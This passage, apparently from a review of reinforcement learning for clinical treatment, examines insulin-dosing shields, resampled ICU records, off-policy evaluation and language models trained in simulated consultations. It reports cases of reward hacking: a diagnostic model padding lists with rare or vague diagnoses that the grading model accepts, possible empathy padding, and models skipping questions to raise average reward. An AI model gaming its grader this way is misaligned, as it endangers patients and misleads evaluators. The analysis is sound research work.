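Three features of the shield limit the protection it gives. The first is that it makes flagged actions less likely but doesn't rule them out. The network gives each action a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities, and the shield subtracts 5, 10 or 15 from the score of a flagged action. Suppose that without the shield the agent would choose a dangerous dose 90% of the time and a safe one otherwise. Subtracting 5 from the dangerous dose's score cuts its probability to 5.7%. If the agent draws its actions at random from these probabilities and the situation lasts an hour, it has about an even chance of picking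 the dangerous dose at least once. Subtracting 10 cuts the probability to 0.04% per decision.

The shield also checks only the doses that the agent favors. If it penalizes all of them, probability moves to doses that it hasn't checked. This dependence on the agent's proposals helps explain why the shield didn't improve PCPO's results in type 1 diabetes, where time in range fell by 0.1 points.

Kwon and colleagues turned off prediction in a zone around 70 mg/dL, the usual threshold for low glucose, because small errors there made the shield recommend snack after snack. The simulated patient refuses insulin below 70, so the remaining risk is between 70 and 80, where the agent can still give a small dose without any forecast of its effect.

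When Kwon and colleagues simulated a patient who followed only half of the recommendations, the shield still added between 1.9 and 5.0 points. But the predictor was trained on data from the same simulator, so its training data already included the kinds of glucose curve that the test patients could have. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that an unannounced meal or sudden stress could make the predictor's forecasts wrong.

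### Sorting records into regular intervals

An agent can also face a different schedule from the one it was trained on. Nurses don't measure glucose or change a drip at regular intervals, but most reinforcement-learning software expects evenly spaced steps. Researchers therefore sort the records into fixed windows, often four hours long, and average what happened in each. In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) reviewed 50 studies that trained agents on patient records and found that 43 had changed the timing in a similar way.

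Suppose a nurse measures a glucose of 250 at 10:10 and raises the insulin at 10:24. With one-hour windows, the recommended method pairs each treatment with the average readings from the previous window, so that no reading taken after the treatment counts as a reason for it. It therefore pairs the insulin increase with the average glucose from 9:00 to 10:00, which may have been normal. The 250 goes into the average for 10:00 to 11:00, which the agent treats as the result of the treatment. The sorted record makes it look as if the nurse raised the insulin for no clear reason and glucose then went up.

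Frost and colleagues counted how often this happens in MIMIC-IV, the Boston hospital's records, using 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin drips. They found 39,342 cases in which staff raised the insulin after a high reading, half of them within 14 minutes, and 2,049 in which staff reduced or stopped it after a low one, half of them within 8 minutes. Sorting reversed the order in more than 70% of cases with one-hour windows, and in more with wider ones. Simple arithmetic gives a similar answer, since two events 14 minutes apart, at a random time of day, fall within the same clock hour 77% of the time and the same four-hour window 94% of the time.

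Averaging also hides emergencies, because readings of 50 and 150 in the same window become a normal 100. It also merges several dose changes within a window into one.

To test whether this harms patients, Frost and colleagues ran a virtual trial on 30 UVA/Padova patients, using 18 for training, 6 for choosing settings and 6 for the final test. The simulation moved in ten-minute steps, but the time between decisions varied at random from ten minutes to two hours. An agent trained in this environment, whose training was stopped at 70–80% of its best performance, stood in for a competent but imperfect doctor. It produced 10 million steps of treatment records, or about 190 years of simulated time.

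Frost and colleagues then prepared several versions of the records and trained the same three learning methods on each. One version kept the real decision times. Another, the interpolated version, split each decision into ten-minute ones, so an infusion rate held for an hour became six separate decisions to keep it. The rest averaged everything over two or four hours. Two of the methods, implicit Q-learning (IQL) and conservative Q-learning (CQL), were standard algorithms for offline reinforcement learning, and the third imitated the doctor's recorded decisions. They trained each combination of version and method 50 times.

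With the real decision times, IQL and CQL clearly outperformed the simulated doctor. With four-hour windows, every method did worse than the doctor, and up to 60% worse than the agents trained on the real times. Results with two-hour windows fell in between, but were still no better than the doctor's. With the interpolated records, IQL improved modestly and the other methods did not improve.

The interpolated version contains no averages or reversals, so reversed order isn't the whole problem. Its fault is the schedule, because an agent trained on it learns to dose as if it could make a correction after ten minutes, when in use it may have to wait two hours. But the same agents also performed disappointingly when Frost and colleagues let them act every ten minutes. They suspect that more decisions gave the agents more chances to drift into situations that the records didn't cover.

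The versions also discounted future rewards at different rates. The discount factor was 0.99 per ten-minute step in the unprocessed records but 0.99 per window in the averaged ones, so a reward a day ahead kept 24% of its weight in the unprocessed version and 94% with four-hour windows. The final scores were undiscounted totals, so this difference should, if anything, have helped the agents trained on averages, and it is unlikely to explain their poor results.

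Frost and colleagues also tried off-policy evaluation, training another network to predict each agent's return from the records, a method called fitted Q-evaluation. For agents trained on two-hour or four-hour averages, it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as good as the doctor's, but those agents actually matched the doctor or did worse. The evaluation used the same averaged records as the training, so it repeated their errors. For IQL and CQL on the unprocessed and interpolated records, the predictions were reasonably accurate.

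The trial is probably a harsh test of averaging in some ways and a lenient one in others. The agent saw only glucose, the infusion rate, carbohydrate and the time of day, so averaging removed a larger share of its information than it might in a hospital record with dozens of measurements. But the gaps between decisions were random, whereas real doctors come back sooner when a patient is getting worse. The timing of their decisions therefore contains information about the patient, which averaging would also destroy.

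### Letting the agent choose when to act

If fixed schedules are a problem, the agent could choose when to make each decision. *MedGym* (2026) tests this idea with a simulator that predicts an intensive-care patient's condition after any length of time instead of a fixed step. A neural network fitted to hospital records provides one model of the whole population and 110 models of individual patients. Agents with a fixed schedule choose only the treatment, while those with an adaptive schedule also choose how long to wait before deciding again.

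In the population model, adaptive timing reduced organ failure more than fixed timing did, especially when the agent could make no more than 15 decisions. Across six comparisons in the 110 individual models, the average SOFA score with adaptive timing ranged from 14% better to 3% worse than with fixed timing, and the differences between patients were larger than most of these average effects.

Adaptive timing, however, lowered the share of safe time steps in five of the six comparisons. *MedGym* counts a step as safe if blood lactate, which rises when tissues lack oxygen, is below 4 mmol/L. Choosing an agent by SOFA alone would have meant choosing one of the least safe, because the agent with the best average SOFA of all twelve, 4.95, kept lactate safe in 86.4% of steps, the second-lowest figure. An agent with a fixed schedule and a built-in safety constraint had a worse SOFA, 6.19, but kept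 lactate safe in 96.6% of steps.

These comparisons measure what an agent gains by controlling its own schedule. Frost and colleagues asked what happens when an agent trained on one schedule has to work on another, and answering that requires a different experiment.

### Estimating performance on invented diseases

Frost and colleagues tested one method of off-policy evaluation. In *EpiCare*, Hargrave, Spaeth and Grosenick (2024) tested five on eight invented diseases. Each disease has several hidden states, and the patient's state determines which of 16 treatments work. The agent sees only symptoms, which overlap between states. It gains reward for relieving symptoms and for remission, and loses reward for giving treatment.

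The training records covered 131,072 patients for each disease and came from a simulated trial that repeatedly assigned each patient a treatment at random, favoring treatments that work well on average. Hargrave and colleagues trained seven kinds of agent, estimated their returns from another 131,072 simulated patients, and then ran each agent in the simulator to measure its true return.

Four of the evaluation methods are forms of importance sampling, the reweighting method from the first section. The plain form uses one weight for the whole course of treatment. The per-decision form weights each reward only by the treatments given up to that point. Both forms have a weighted variant, which divides by the total of the weights to keep a few patients from dominating the estimate. The fifth, the direct method, fits a regression model that predicts returns. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square)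 error for four agents. For scale, CQL's true return on one disease was about 79.

| Evaluation method | Imitation | IQL | DQN | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 2.3 | 37.1 | 35.4 | 37.7 |
| Weighted | 2.3 | 35.0 | 10.9 | 10.7 |
| Per-decision | 2.3 | 38.3 | 57.9 | 56.0 |
| Weighted per-decision | 6.7 | 30.7 | 44.4 | 46.9 |
| Direct method | 12.3 | 46.9 | 93.5 | 106.4 |

The estimates were good for an agent that imitates the recorded treatment, but that is where they are least needed. For the agents that treated patients best, most errors were between 30 and 110 points. The weighted form had much smaller errors, near 11, for CQL and DQN (a deep Q-network, an older and simpler method). But on the disease where CQL's return was 79, DQN's was 77 and IQL's was 76.5, so even with an error of 11 the estimates can't reliably rank the three agents.

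The evaluation used about 45 times as many patients as the largest real trial of this type, which had 2,876. The agents needed far fewer patients to learn something useful. DQN was the first to outperform simulated standard care, at 2,048 patients, although below 256 it did worse than choosing treatments at random. A hospital could therefore have enough data to train a good agent but far too little to confirm that it works well.

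On one disease, Hargrave and colleagues also trained agents on records from simulated standard care instead of the trial's records. The simulated doctor picked the treatment that works best on average, adjusted it as the patient responded, and avoided anything that would worsen a severe symptom. With this doctor's records, CQL's return fell from 79 to 54, and DQN's from 77 to −60. The doctor rarely tried treatments that seemed poor on average, so DQN had little data to correct its overestimates of them. Ordinary hospital records are more like this doctor's than like a randomized trial's.

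The diseases are invented, and Hargrave and colleagues warn against treating any of them as a model of a real one. They expect real patients to be harder, and these methods to perform no better on them than in the simulator. That seems likely for importance sampling, which gets worse as courses of treatment get longer, but other simulator settings could give different errors.

### Training on varied patients

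The obvious response to the gap Kwon and colleagues describe is to train on more than one simulated patient. Domain randomization, a method from robotics, does this by drawing new simulator constants at the start of each episode, so the agent can't rely on one set.

Suppose glucose is 220 mg/dL and one unit of insulin lowers it by 50 in the training patient. Two units bring it to 120, so the agent learns to give two. In a patient whose glucose falls by 90 per unit, the same dose brings it to 40, which is too low. If training includes patients whose glucose falls by 30, 50 and 90 per unit, the agent can learn to give 1.5 units, which leaves them at 175, 145 and 85, all in range, though the original patient ends up a little higher than necessary.

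This works only if the spread is narrow. If one unit lowers glucose by anywhere from 20 to 120, the least sensitive patient needs at least 2 units to get below 180, but the most sensitive can take at most 1.25 without going below 70, so no single dose suits both. The agent has to give a small dose, see how far glucose falls and adjust. To learn this, it needs a record of earlier doses and readings as well as varied patients in training.

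The experiments in this section offer only indirect evidence of how much agents gain from training on varied patients. Kwon and colleagues trained on one patient to imitate a shortage of data, and did not test training on several. Frost and colleagues' best agents learned from the records of 18 patients and outperformed the simulated doctor on 6 others, so their skill carried over to new patients, but the study had no agent trained on a single patient for comparison. In *EpiCare*, where patients start in different hidden states, all seven kinds of agent received the patient's full history, but only four outperformed standard care. Hargrave and colleagues take that as a sign that those four learned to tell the hidden states apart.

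*MedGym* measures how much worse agents perform when their training ignores differences between patients. Its developers trained some agents in the population model and others in an individual patient's own model, then tested them all in the individual's model. Average SOFA was 15% to 28% lower for the agents trained on the individual. Part of that advantage comes from testing them in the same simulator they trained in, with any errors it has. A real patient also arrives without the days of records needed to fit a personal model. The population model represents one typical patient, so agents trained in it had no practice telling patients apart, which domain randomization would have given them.

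Randomly varying the virtual patients' constants can't add anything the simulator doesn't model. If the simulator leaves out infection, no patient will ever get an infection, even across a thousand sets of constants.

### A near-perfect cure rate

One agent trained on a single simulated patient did work almost as well on others. Petersen and colleagues trained it in *Precision medicine as a control problem*, and it is the sepsis agent that at first kept patients alive without curing them. Its simulator is an agent-based model of inflammation, in which many simulated cells each follow simple rules for responding to infection and injury. (The "agents" in that name are the cells, not the learning program.) The learning agent takes measurements from the whole body and raises or lowers immune-signalling molecules in response.

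After training, none of the simulated patients with the training constants died. Petersen and colleagues then tested the policy on 500 other sets of constants, and average mortality fell from 49% without treatment to 0.8% with it.

In the model, adjusting treatment to the patient's response made a large difference, since earlier attempts to treat the same simulated patients with several signalling molecules had not lowered mortality for all of them. This gives researchers a hypothesis to test in the laboratory, but it doesn't mean that 99% of people with sepsis could be saved this way. Petersen and colleagues note that two decades of trials had produced no approved drug for sepsis. Using the policy on a ward would require drugs that can raise or lower many signalling molecules on demand, and measurements fast enough to guide them.

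A near-perfect score is also hard to interpret. The 0.8% could mean that the agent found an excellent treatment, or that the model makes sepsis too easy to control, perhaps because it leaves out failing kidneys, old age or a second infection. Results from the 500 test patients can't show which explanation is right, because these patients differ from the training patient only in their constants and so share any mistaken rule about how cells respond.

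The researchers wanted to know how an agent trained on simulated patients would perform on real ones, but every experiment in this section moves the agent from one simulated patient, schedule or set of records to another. In Kwon and colleagues' test, for example, the new patients have different insulin sensitivities but follow the same equations. Real patients would also differ in ways the equations leave out, so the measured gap of about 10 points is neither an estimate of the real gap nor a guaranteed minimum.

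Failure in such a test is therefore more informative than success. An agent that can't treat nine other virtual patients is unlikely to cope with real ones, and its developer can reject or retrain it without risk to anyone. Success shows only that the agent can handle the kinds of variation its developers thought to include. None of these five research groups ran the stricter test of training an agent in one simulator and testing it in another, built by different people from different equations and data.

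## Experiments with language models trained on simulated consultations

A language model that questions a patient gets only the information it asks for, whereas an insulin agent gets a new sensor reading every five minutes whatever it does. Training can therefore change how much information the language model gathers before it acts. Designers usually reduce the reward for each question asked, because questions take time, and a lucky guess earns the same reward as a justified decision. As a result, the model may learn to stop asking questions too soon.

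### Learning from a group of consultations

The four research groups in this section all trained their models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Where the insulin agent used a critic, GRPO compares several attempts at the same case:

1. The model holds several consultations, often eight, with the same simulated patient. It picks its words partly at random, so the consultations differ.
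2. The program gives each finished consultation a reward.
3. It subtracts the group's average from each reward and usually divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The answer is called the advantage.
4. It adjusts the model so that everything the model wrote in an above-average consultation becomes more likely, and everything in a below-average one less likely. The patient's replies don't count, because the model didn't write them.

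Suppose that, for an emergency patient, the model receives a reward of 0.83 if it asks four questions and orders emergency treatment, but 0.17 if it asks one question and admits the patient to an ordinary bed. If one of eight consultations is thorough, the average reward is 0.25. The thorough consultation gets an advantage of about +2.6 and the others about −0.4, so training pushes the model strongly towards asking those four questions. If all eight stop after one question, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from this patient. A model that is thorough 5% of the time will produce a group of eight with no thorough consultation about two-thirds of the time.

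Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the size of the difference in reward. Suppose a patient with a harmless complaint gets the right treatment in all eight consultations, but in four of them the model asks one extra question, which lowers the reward by 0.03. The shorter consultations get an advantage of +1 and the longer ones −1. The advantages would be the same if four consultations had rescued an emergency patient and four had not. Harmless complaints are much more common, so most of the training signal can come from small differences in reward on those cases.

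### Consultations with a known best policy

Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, studied this problem with simulated patients and grading that both follow fixed rules. They wrote three tasks:

- **Medication refills.** The model decides whether to approve, change, refuse or escalate a repeat prescription. It can ask about 12 findings, such as declining kidney function.
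- **Diagnostics.** A patient has chest or abdominal pain, and the model chooses among five actions, including emergency treatment. It can ask about 18 findings.
- **Dosing.** The model chooses no blood thinner, a reduced dose or a full dose, weighing the risk of a clot against the risk of a bleed. It can ask about six findings.

Each patient has a hidden level of risk and a fixed list of findings, each present or absent. The model requests one finding at a time in a set format, and the program looks it up. The conversation ends when the model commits to an action, and the reward is

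reward = U − 0.03 × number of questions

where U is a value that Murphy and Saenz assigned to each action at each level of risk. The 0.83 and 0.17 above are real rewards from one of their emergency cases. Emergency treatment there has a U of 0.95 and admission a U of 0.20.

Murphy and Saenz know every probability in the simulator, so they can calculate the best policy exactly. Before each question, this policy calculates how every possible answer would change the best action. It stops when no remaining question would improve the expected result by more than the penalty for asking it. In diagnostics, it asks about 3.9 questions on average.

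They trained MedGemma, a medical language model with 4 billion parameters, on 300 simulated cases per task, then ran 12 consultations on each of 60 new cases. They counted a case as supported if at least one of its 12 consultations earned a reward within 0.03 of the best policy's. This standard is generous because a model that succeeds in one consultation out of ten would pass on 72% of cases.

### A higher average from fewer questions

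The simplest training used only the reward above. In diagnostics, this training raised the average reward but lowered the reward on high-risk patients. The outcome-only and information-reward rows are averages over three training runs, and each of the other rows comes from a single run.

| Diagnostics | Overall reward | High-risk reward | Moderate-risk cases supported | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
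| Untrained model | 0.251 | 0.160 | 26% | 2.5 |
| Outcome-only training | 0.285 | 0.098 | 38% | 1.8 |
| With information reward | 0.313 | 0.157 | 67% | 2.1 |
| Separate phases, best checkpoint | 0.329 | 0.248 | 63% | 4.4 |
| Separate phases, end of training | 0.304 | 0.158 | 74% | 5.0 |

Outcome-only training cut the number of questions the model asked to less than half the number the best policy asks. Avoiding the penalties for those questions accounts for about 0.020 of the 0.034 rise in reward, so the model's choice of action improved only slightly. In the emergency case above, the model most often asked one question and admitted the patient, in 6 of 12 consultations.

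The test set contained only two high-risk patients. A fall of 0.062 in their reward lowers the overall average by just 0.002, so anyone watching the average would miss it. But two patients are also too few to establish that outcome-only training harms high-risk patients in general. The untrained model could manage one of the two, and one of the three training runs lost that ability. Average support for high-risk cases therefore fell from 50% to 33%. (The paper's text gives 0.038 for this figure, but its tables give 0.33, which matches the account of the three runs.)

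Seven of the 60 patients in the refill task were high-risk. For this task, Murphy and Saenz first trained the model to imitate worked examples, then applied GRPO.

| Refills | Overall reward | High-risk reward | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.386 | 0.151 | 2.2 |
| After worked examples | 0.318 | 0.195 | 2.8 |
| Then outcome-only training | 0.431 | 0.032 | 1.3 |
| Then training with information reward | 0.415 | 0.043 | 1.6 |

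The worked examples made the model more careful and better with high-risk patients, but GRPO reversed both improvements. Murphy and Saenz attribute the higher average to fewer questions, but this explains only 0.045 of the 0.113 rise after outcome-only training. Most of the rest must come from better actions for the other 53 patients. All three trained versions still count as supporting every high-risk case by the standard of one success in 12, so that standard is a poor guide to a typical consultation.

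Training failed to find the best policy, which is different from reward hacking, although Murphy and Saenz label some of these policies as exploits. They tested the model with the same reward and simulator they trained it in. The best policy for that reward asks more questions and scores higher, so the reward did not favor short consultations overall. Training probably missed this policy because asking less was an easy improvement on common cases and thorough consultations with high-risk patients were rare. This is a third way for an agent to treat patients badly, and a better reward or a more faithful simulated patient might not prevent it.

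### Paying for information

Murphy and Saenz's remedy was an extra reward during training for questions that reduce uncertainty about the hidden risk:

bonus = λ × (uncertainty before the answer − uncertainty after it)

Uncertainty here is entropy, which is zero when the model's findings determine the patient's risk level and highest when every level is equally likely. λ sets the size of the bonus, which is zero for a repeated question.

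Over a whole consultation, the bonuses add up to λ times the total fall in uncertainty. This is a shaped reward whose final potential isn't zero, so the shaping theorem doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same. The model gets more reward for being certain when it commits, even if the extra certainty could not change the treatment. Murphy and Saenz therefore don't claim that the bonus leaves the best policy unchanged.

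In diagnostics, the bonus helped at λ = 0.2. The clearest gain was among the 35 moderate-risk patients, where support rose from 38% with outcome-only training to 67% with the bonus. The overall gain was smaller, and the ranges of the three runs overlap. The model still asked only 2.1 questions on average, so it seems to have learned to ask better questions but not enough of them. In refills, the bonus kept the high-risk reward at 0.205 early in training, when it had already fallen to −0.007 with outcome-only training, but this advantage had almost disappeared by the end.

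In the dosing task, a useful question lowers the entropy by about 0.33, so the bonus outweighs the 0.03 penalty for asking once λ exceeds 0.03 ÷ 0.33, or about 0.09.

| Dosing | Overall reward | Reward, high clot risk | Questions | Consultations with one question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | −0.022 | 0.396 | 2.8 | 74% |
| λ = 0 (outcome only) | −0.012 | 0.627 | 1.4 | 91% |
| λ = 0.03 | −0.010 | 0.825 | 1.2 | 93% |
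| λ = 0.1 | −0.036 | 0.556 | 2.7 | 62% |
| λ = 0.2 | −0.091 | 0.446 | 4.1 | 31% |

Murphy and Saenz regard λ = 0.1 as the best calibrated setting because its average of 2.7 questions is close to the 3.0 that the best policy asks on these test cases. That average is misleading, because if 62% of consultations contain one question, the rest must average more than five, and few may have been near the right length. The overall reward was also lower than before training.

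The six patients with a high clot risk did best at λ = 0.03, when the model asked the fewest questions. Murphy and Saenz inspected similar-looking consultations from outcome-only training and found that the model treated aggressively on little information. This policy suits patients who need a full dose, whether or not the model has found out that they need it. λ = 0.03 would have seemed the safest setting to anyone looking only at the high-risk group. The task also had little room for improvement, since the best policy earns only 0.075 more than giving everyone the best single dose without asking any questions.

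Separating asking from acting more strictly had the opposite fault. In the "separate phases" version, the model first only asks questions and is rewarded for findings that reveal the hidden risk. It then only chooses an action. Partway through training in diagnostics, it could handle both high-risk patients, but the gain had disappeared by the end. Murphy and Saenz had also picked that checkpoint by its score on the test cases. Support for low-risk cases fell from 48% to 4%, though many of those patients may still have got the right treatment, because two needless questions are enough to miss the 0.03 margin.

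### When the starting model lacks the rare case

GRPO can reinforce only what the model already does sometimes. Murphy and Saenz tested this by training models on worked examples with too few emergencies. When they removed every high-risk example, the model never chose emergency treatment, so no group of consultations could contain a success to learn from.

With 30% of the high-risk examples kept, the model chose emergency treatment in 21% of consultations. Its overall reward on 200 new cases was 0.337, higher than any model in the diagnostics table, although that table comes from a smaller test set. Its reward on the 14 high-risk patients was −0.285. For each of these patients, at least one consultation in 12 succeeded, so GRPO had successful consultations to learn from.

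The information reward raised the high-risk reward to 0.092, but support fell from all 14 high-risk patients to two, and the overall reward fell to 0.236. The model had learned to avoid the worst mistakes without learning the right procedure. Training in separate phases left five of the 14 high-risk patients supported and cut support for low-risk patients from 92% to 16%. Each result comes from a single training run, but a sample of 14 high-risk patients is better evidence than a sample of two. The practical lesson is to include emergencies in the worked examples rather than count on reinforcement learning to restore them.

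### When a language model does the grading

Murphy and Saenz's grader looks up a number in a table, so it can't misinterpret an answer. Most consultations have no such table, so researchers use a second language model to grade the first, and the second model's mistakes become part of the reward. These faults are unintentional, unlike the ones earlier experimenters deliberately put in an insulin agent's reward.

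In *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 959 pathology cases. The model reads a description of a tissue sample, lists up to ten possible diagnoses and requests further tests. A larger model checks whether the true diagnosis is on the list. Hua and colleagues found two kinds of reward hacking. The model added rare diseases to every list to raise the chance of a match, and it used broad categories that the larger model accepted as matches for many diseases.

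Part of their answer was a reward that depends on the position of the correct diagnosis. If it is in position i, the reward is

e^(−i/τ) ÷ (the sum of e^(−j/τ) over every position j in the list)

With τ = 0.8, a correct diagnosis earns a reward of 1 on its own, about 0.78 when it is first in a list of two, 0.715 when first of five, and 0.713 when first of ten. Adding diagnoses to an already long list therefore barely lowers the reward. A larger τ penalizes extra diagnoses more, and Hua and colleagues raised it to 1.5 for cases that already had test results.

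With a plain right-or-wrong reward, the model listed 9.6 diagnoses on average, almost the maximum. With the position-based reward, it listed 7.4 on average, and the list contained the correct diagnosis slightly more often (64.8% against 62.4%). Accuracy of the final diagnosis rose from 31.4% to 38.2%.

The other part was a penalty of 0.3 for lists with contradictory or overly vague entries. To detect vagueness, the grader compares each entry with diagnoses that are easily confused with the true one. An entry that matches most of them, as "malignant tumor" might, is too broad to count. Only 384 of the training cases included these similar diagnoses, so the grader had nothing to compare entries with in the other 60%. Hua and colleagues don't report a run without the penalty, so its effect is unknown.

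One of the paper's examples suggests that the problem persisted. For a growth on a woman's eyelid, the trained model listed ten diagnoses, but not the correct one, Kaposi sarcoma. Eight of the ten began with "metastatic", including "metastatic tumor" and "metastatic lipoma". The first could be almost any cancer that has spread, and the second is nearly a contradiction, because lipomas are benign.

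*DOCTOR-R1* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) scores each of the doctor's turns from −5 to +5 on eight qualities, including safety, medical accuracy and empathy, and combines the scores into a weighted average between −1 and 1. A negative score for safety replaces the average with −1, and a negative score for reasoning or accuracy replaces it with −0.75, so kindness can't make up for dangerous advice. The final diagnosis earns 1 if correct and 0.5 if partly correct.

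Empathy has a weight of 0.5 out of a total of 6.2. Raising it from neutral to perfect adds 0.08 to a turn, or 0.8 over the maximum of ten turns. If the rewards simply add up, a sympathetic sentence in every turn earns more reward than turning a partly correct diagnosis into a correct one. The veto wouldn't stop this, because repeating a kind sentence is harmless. Grading empathy once for the whole consultation would remove the incentive to repeat it.

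On MAQuE, a test with simulated patients and its own grading model, training raised the empathy score from 43 to 94. Diagnostic accuracy rose from 49% to 60%, but coverage of the relevant questions rose only from 34 to 39. This pattern could mean that the model really improved or that it only learned to produce what the grading model scores highly. Five people without medical training did prefer Doctor-R1's empathy to that of four other models when they compared anonymous conversations. The turn-by-turn rewards also seem to help with diagnosis, since accuracy was only 52% when Lai and colleagues trained without them. They describe the grading model's judgments as proxies for human expertise, not replacements for it.

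### When a language model plays the patient

The eyelid case also shows a fault in the simulated patient. The trained model's request for molecular testing ("e.g., FISH, PCR, etc.") did not specify a target. The program that supplies test results replied that both tests were positive for HHV-8, the virus that causes Kaposi sarcoma, and the model then gave the correct diagnosis. A real laboratory would have asked which virus to test for. In Hua and colleagues' system, the program has access to the true diagnosis, so a vague request can reveal it.

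The program needs the diagnosis because most case reports contain few test results. It reuses any the report contains, looks up others in a database linking 1,629 diseases to 465 tissue markers, and uses a language model to fill in the rest. By Hua and colleagues' measure, 84.8% of its results were correct, compared with 80.2% for a language model without the diagnosis or the database.

A designer can separate the two kinds of fault by changing one part at a time. If human doctors regrade the same transcripts and reach different scores, the fault is in the grader. If their scores match the grader's but the model does worse when an actor or a differently built simulator plays the patient, the fault is in the original simulated patient. The results are harder to interpret when the parts share a source, as in Doctor-R1, where the doctor, patient and grader all began as copies of the same 8-billion-parameter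 model. If that model is wrong about how a disease presents, the patient can describe it wrongly, the doctor can learn the error, and the grader can score it as correct.

In *ResidencyRL*, Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) deliberately made their simulated patients less helpful. They generated 57,000 scenarios and had Google's Gemini 3.5 play the patients, with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the doctor in training. Some consultations are routine, some contain a hidden important fact, and some feature patients who resist or mislead the doctor. In one scenario, a woman with swollen lips says that she takes "a blood pressure pill" and gives its name only if the doctor asks for it directly. The name matters because ACE inhibitors, a common type of blood pressure drug, can cause this swelling. A consultation can run to 60 messages. A grading model scores diagnosis, treatment plan, thoroughness, communication,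 records and style, with penalties for unsafe conduct.

On new scenarios with difficult patients, the share of consultations with a good diagnostic score rose from 81% to 88%, and the rate of missed warning signs fell by 31%. These measures resemble the ones the model was trained to improve, so outside checks are stronger evidence. Specialist doctors who didn't know which model was which preferred the trained one in 87.6% of 97 cases, which makes it unlikely that the gains came only from exploiting the grader. They preferred it less often for its treatment plan (75.3%) than for its information gathering (90.7%).

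Liévin and colleagues also tested the model on different patients, using two other benchmarks, AgentClinic (which Schmidgall helped create) and CRAFT-MD. The results improved, but the paper's summary calls the improvements only "directional". The patients in both benchmarks are also simulated, so they could share faults with the training patients, such as answering more clearly than a frightened or confused person would. Liévin and colleagues say a prospective study with real patients is still needed to confirm that what the model learned in simulation makes care safe and effective.

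## Evidence from hospital records in sepsis and ventilation

Developers of insulin agents can train them on UVA/Padova, but intensive care has no validated simulator for most of its treatment decisions. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) reports no expert consensus on safe dosing for sepsis and no high-performance simulator for exploring safety limits. Researchers therefore work from hospital records. Some use the records to fit a model that predicts a patient's next state, as GYMIC does, and train an agent inside it. Others use offline reinforcement learning without such a model, training the critic directly on the recorded steps.

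Either way, somebody still chose the reward formula, so it can have the same faults as in a simulator. An insulin agent training in a simulator can try a large dose and get a simulated result, whereas an agent that learns from records has only the results of doses that doctors gave, often for reasons nobody wrote down. After training, its developers can't run the policy on the same patients and count the deaths, so they have to estimate the result by off-policy evaluation or run the policy in a model fitted to similar records.

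### A reward made from SOFA and lactate

Raghu and colleagues set out a sepsis reward in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017) that several later groups reused. At each step the agent receives

reward = C₀ × [1 if SOFA is unchanged and above 0, otherwise 0] + C₁ × (new SOFA − old SOFA) + C₂ × tanh(new lactate − old lactate)

and at the end it receives +15 if the patient survived intensive care and −15 if not. *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (2024), which reuses the formula, gives the coefficients as C₀ = −0.025, C₁ = −0.125 and C₂ = −2. The function tanh stays close to its input for small numbers and never goes beyond 1 or −1. Raghu and colleagues chose it because the largest changes in lactate were far bigger than the average one, and they wanted to cap the reward for any single step at 2 points.

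The rewards for survival and death differ by 30 points, so 0.3 points are equivalent to one percentage point of survival. On that scale, the SOFA term is fairly harmless. It breaks the conditions of the shaping theorem because it omits the discount factor and the final potential is not set to zero. But even the worst possible SOFA score of 24 makes a difference of only 3 points, and a low final score usually goes with survival anyway. The penalty for an unchanged score is also small. The agent loses 0.25 points if a patient's score stays at 5 for ten steps, but nothing if it alternates between 5 and 6. This makes no clinical sense but will rarely change a decision.

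The lactate term is a bigger problem, because the tanh of a change in lactate is not a change in any function of the patient's state. If lactate falls from 6 to 2 in one step, the agent receives 2 × tanh(4) = 2.00 points. If it falls by 1 in each of four steps, the agent receives 4 × 2 × tanh(1) = 6.09. The slower recovery receives three times as much reward, and the extra 4.09 points equal the expected reward from raising the chance of survival by nearly 14 percentage points.

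The same fault appears when lactate rises and then returns to its starting level. If it jumps from 2 to 6 and falls back in four equal steps, the agent loses 2.00 points and gains 6.09. Potential-based terms would cancel around this loop, apart from the effect of discounting. An agent that learns from records can't find such a loop by experimenting, but its critic will still give higher values to treatments that were followed by sudden rises and slow falls. Dividing lactate by a constant before taking the tanh would reduce the problem, and applying the tanh to lactate itself before taking the discounted difference would remove it.

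The formula is also easy to miscopy. *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* prints C₂ in front of the SOFA term, where Raghu and colleagues have C₁. This is probably a misprint, since the paper also lists a value for C₁. A programmer who followed the printed version would make each SOFA point worth 2 instead of 0.125, and a fall of 8 points would then earn a larger reward than survival.

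In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2018), Raghu, Komorowski and Singh kept the reward, including its lactate term, but fitted a model of the patient to the records and trained an agent with it. According to Riachi and colleagues, they used a small learning rate to limit how far the policy could move from the clinicians' policy. This is a sensible precaution because a fitted model is most reliable for treatments that doctors often gave.

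### The AI Clinician

Komorowski and colleagues' AI Clinician (2018) recommends doses of fluid and vasopressors for sepsis. Its reward is +100 if the patient is alive after 90 days and −100 if not, with no use of clinical scores. Riachi and colleagues consider this kind of reward simpler and less prone to misspecification than one based on SOFA. The designer must still choose when to measure survival. *medR* counts only deaths in intensive care, because an agent penalized for a death 60 days after discharge might wrongly learn that stabilizing and discharging the patient was a mistake. Counting only those deaths carries the opposite risk, since the agent isn't penalized when a patient leaves intensive care too ill and later dies.

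The AI Clinician sorts patients into groups with similar measurements and chooses one of 25 dose combinations for each group. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) respond to a critique by Jeter and colleagues. They give further details of the method and say the system showed how reinforcement learning could make useful recommendations from intensive-care data. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) discusses how to judge such agents. Its authors include Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, who developed the AI Clinician, so the debate was not simply between the system's developers and outsiders.

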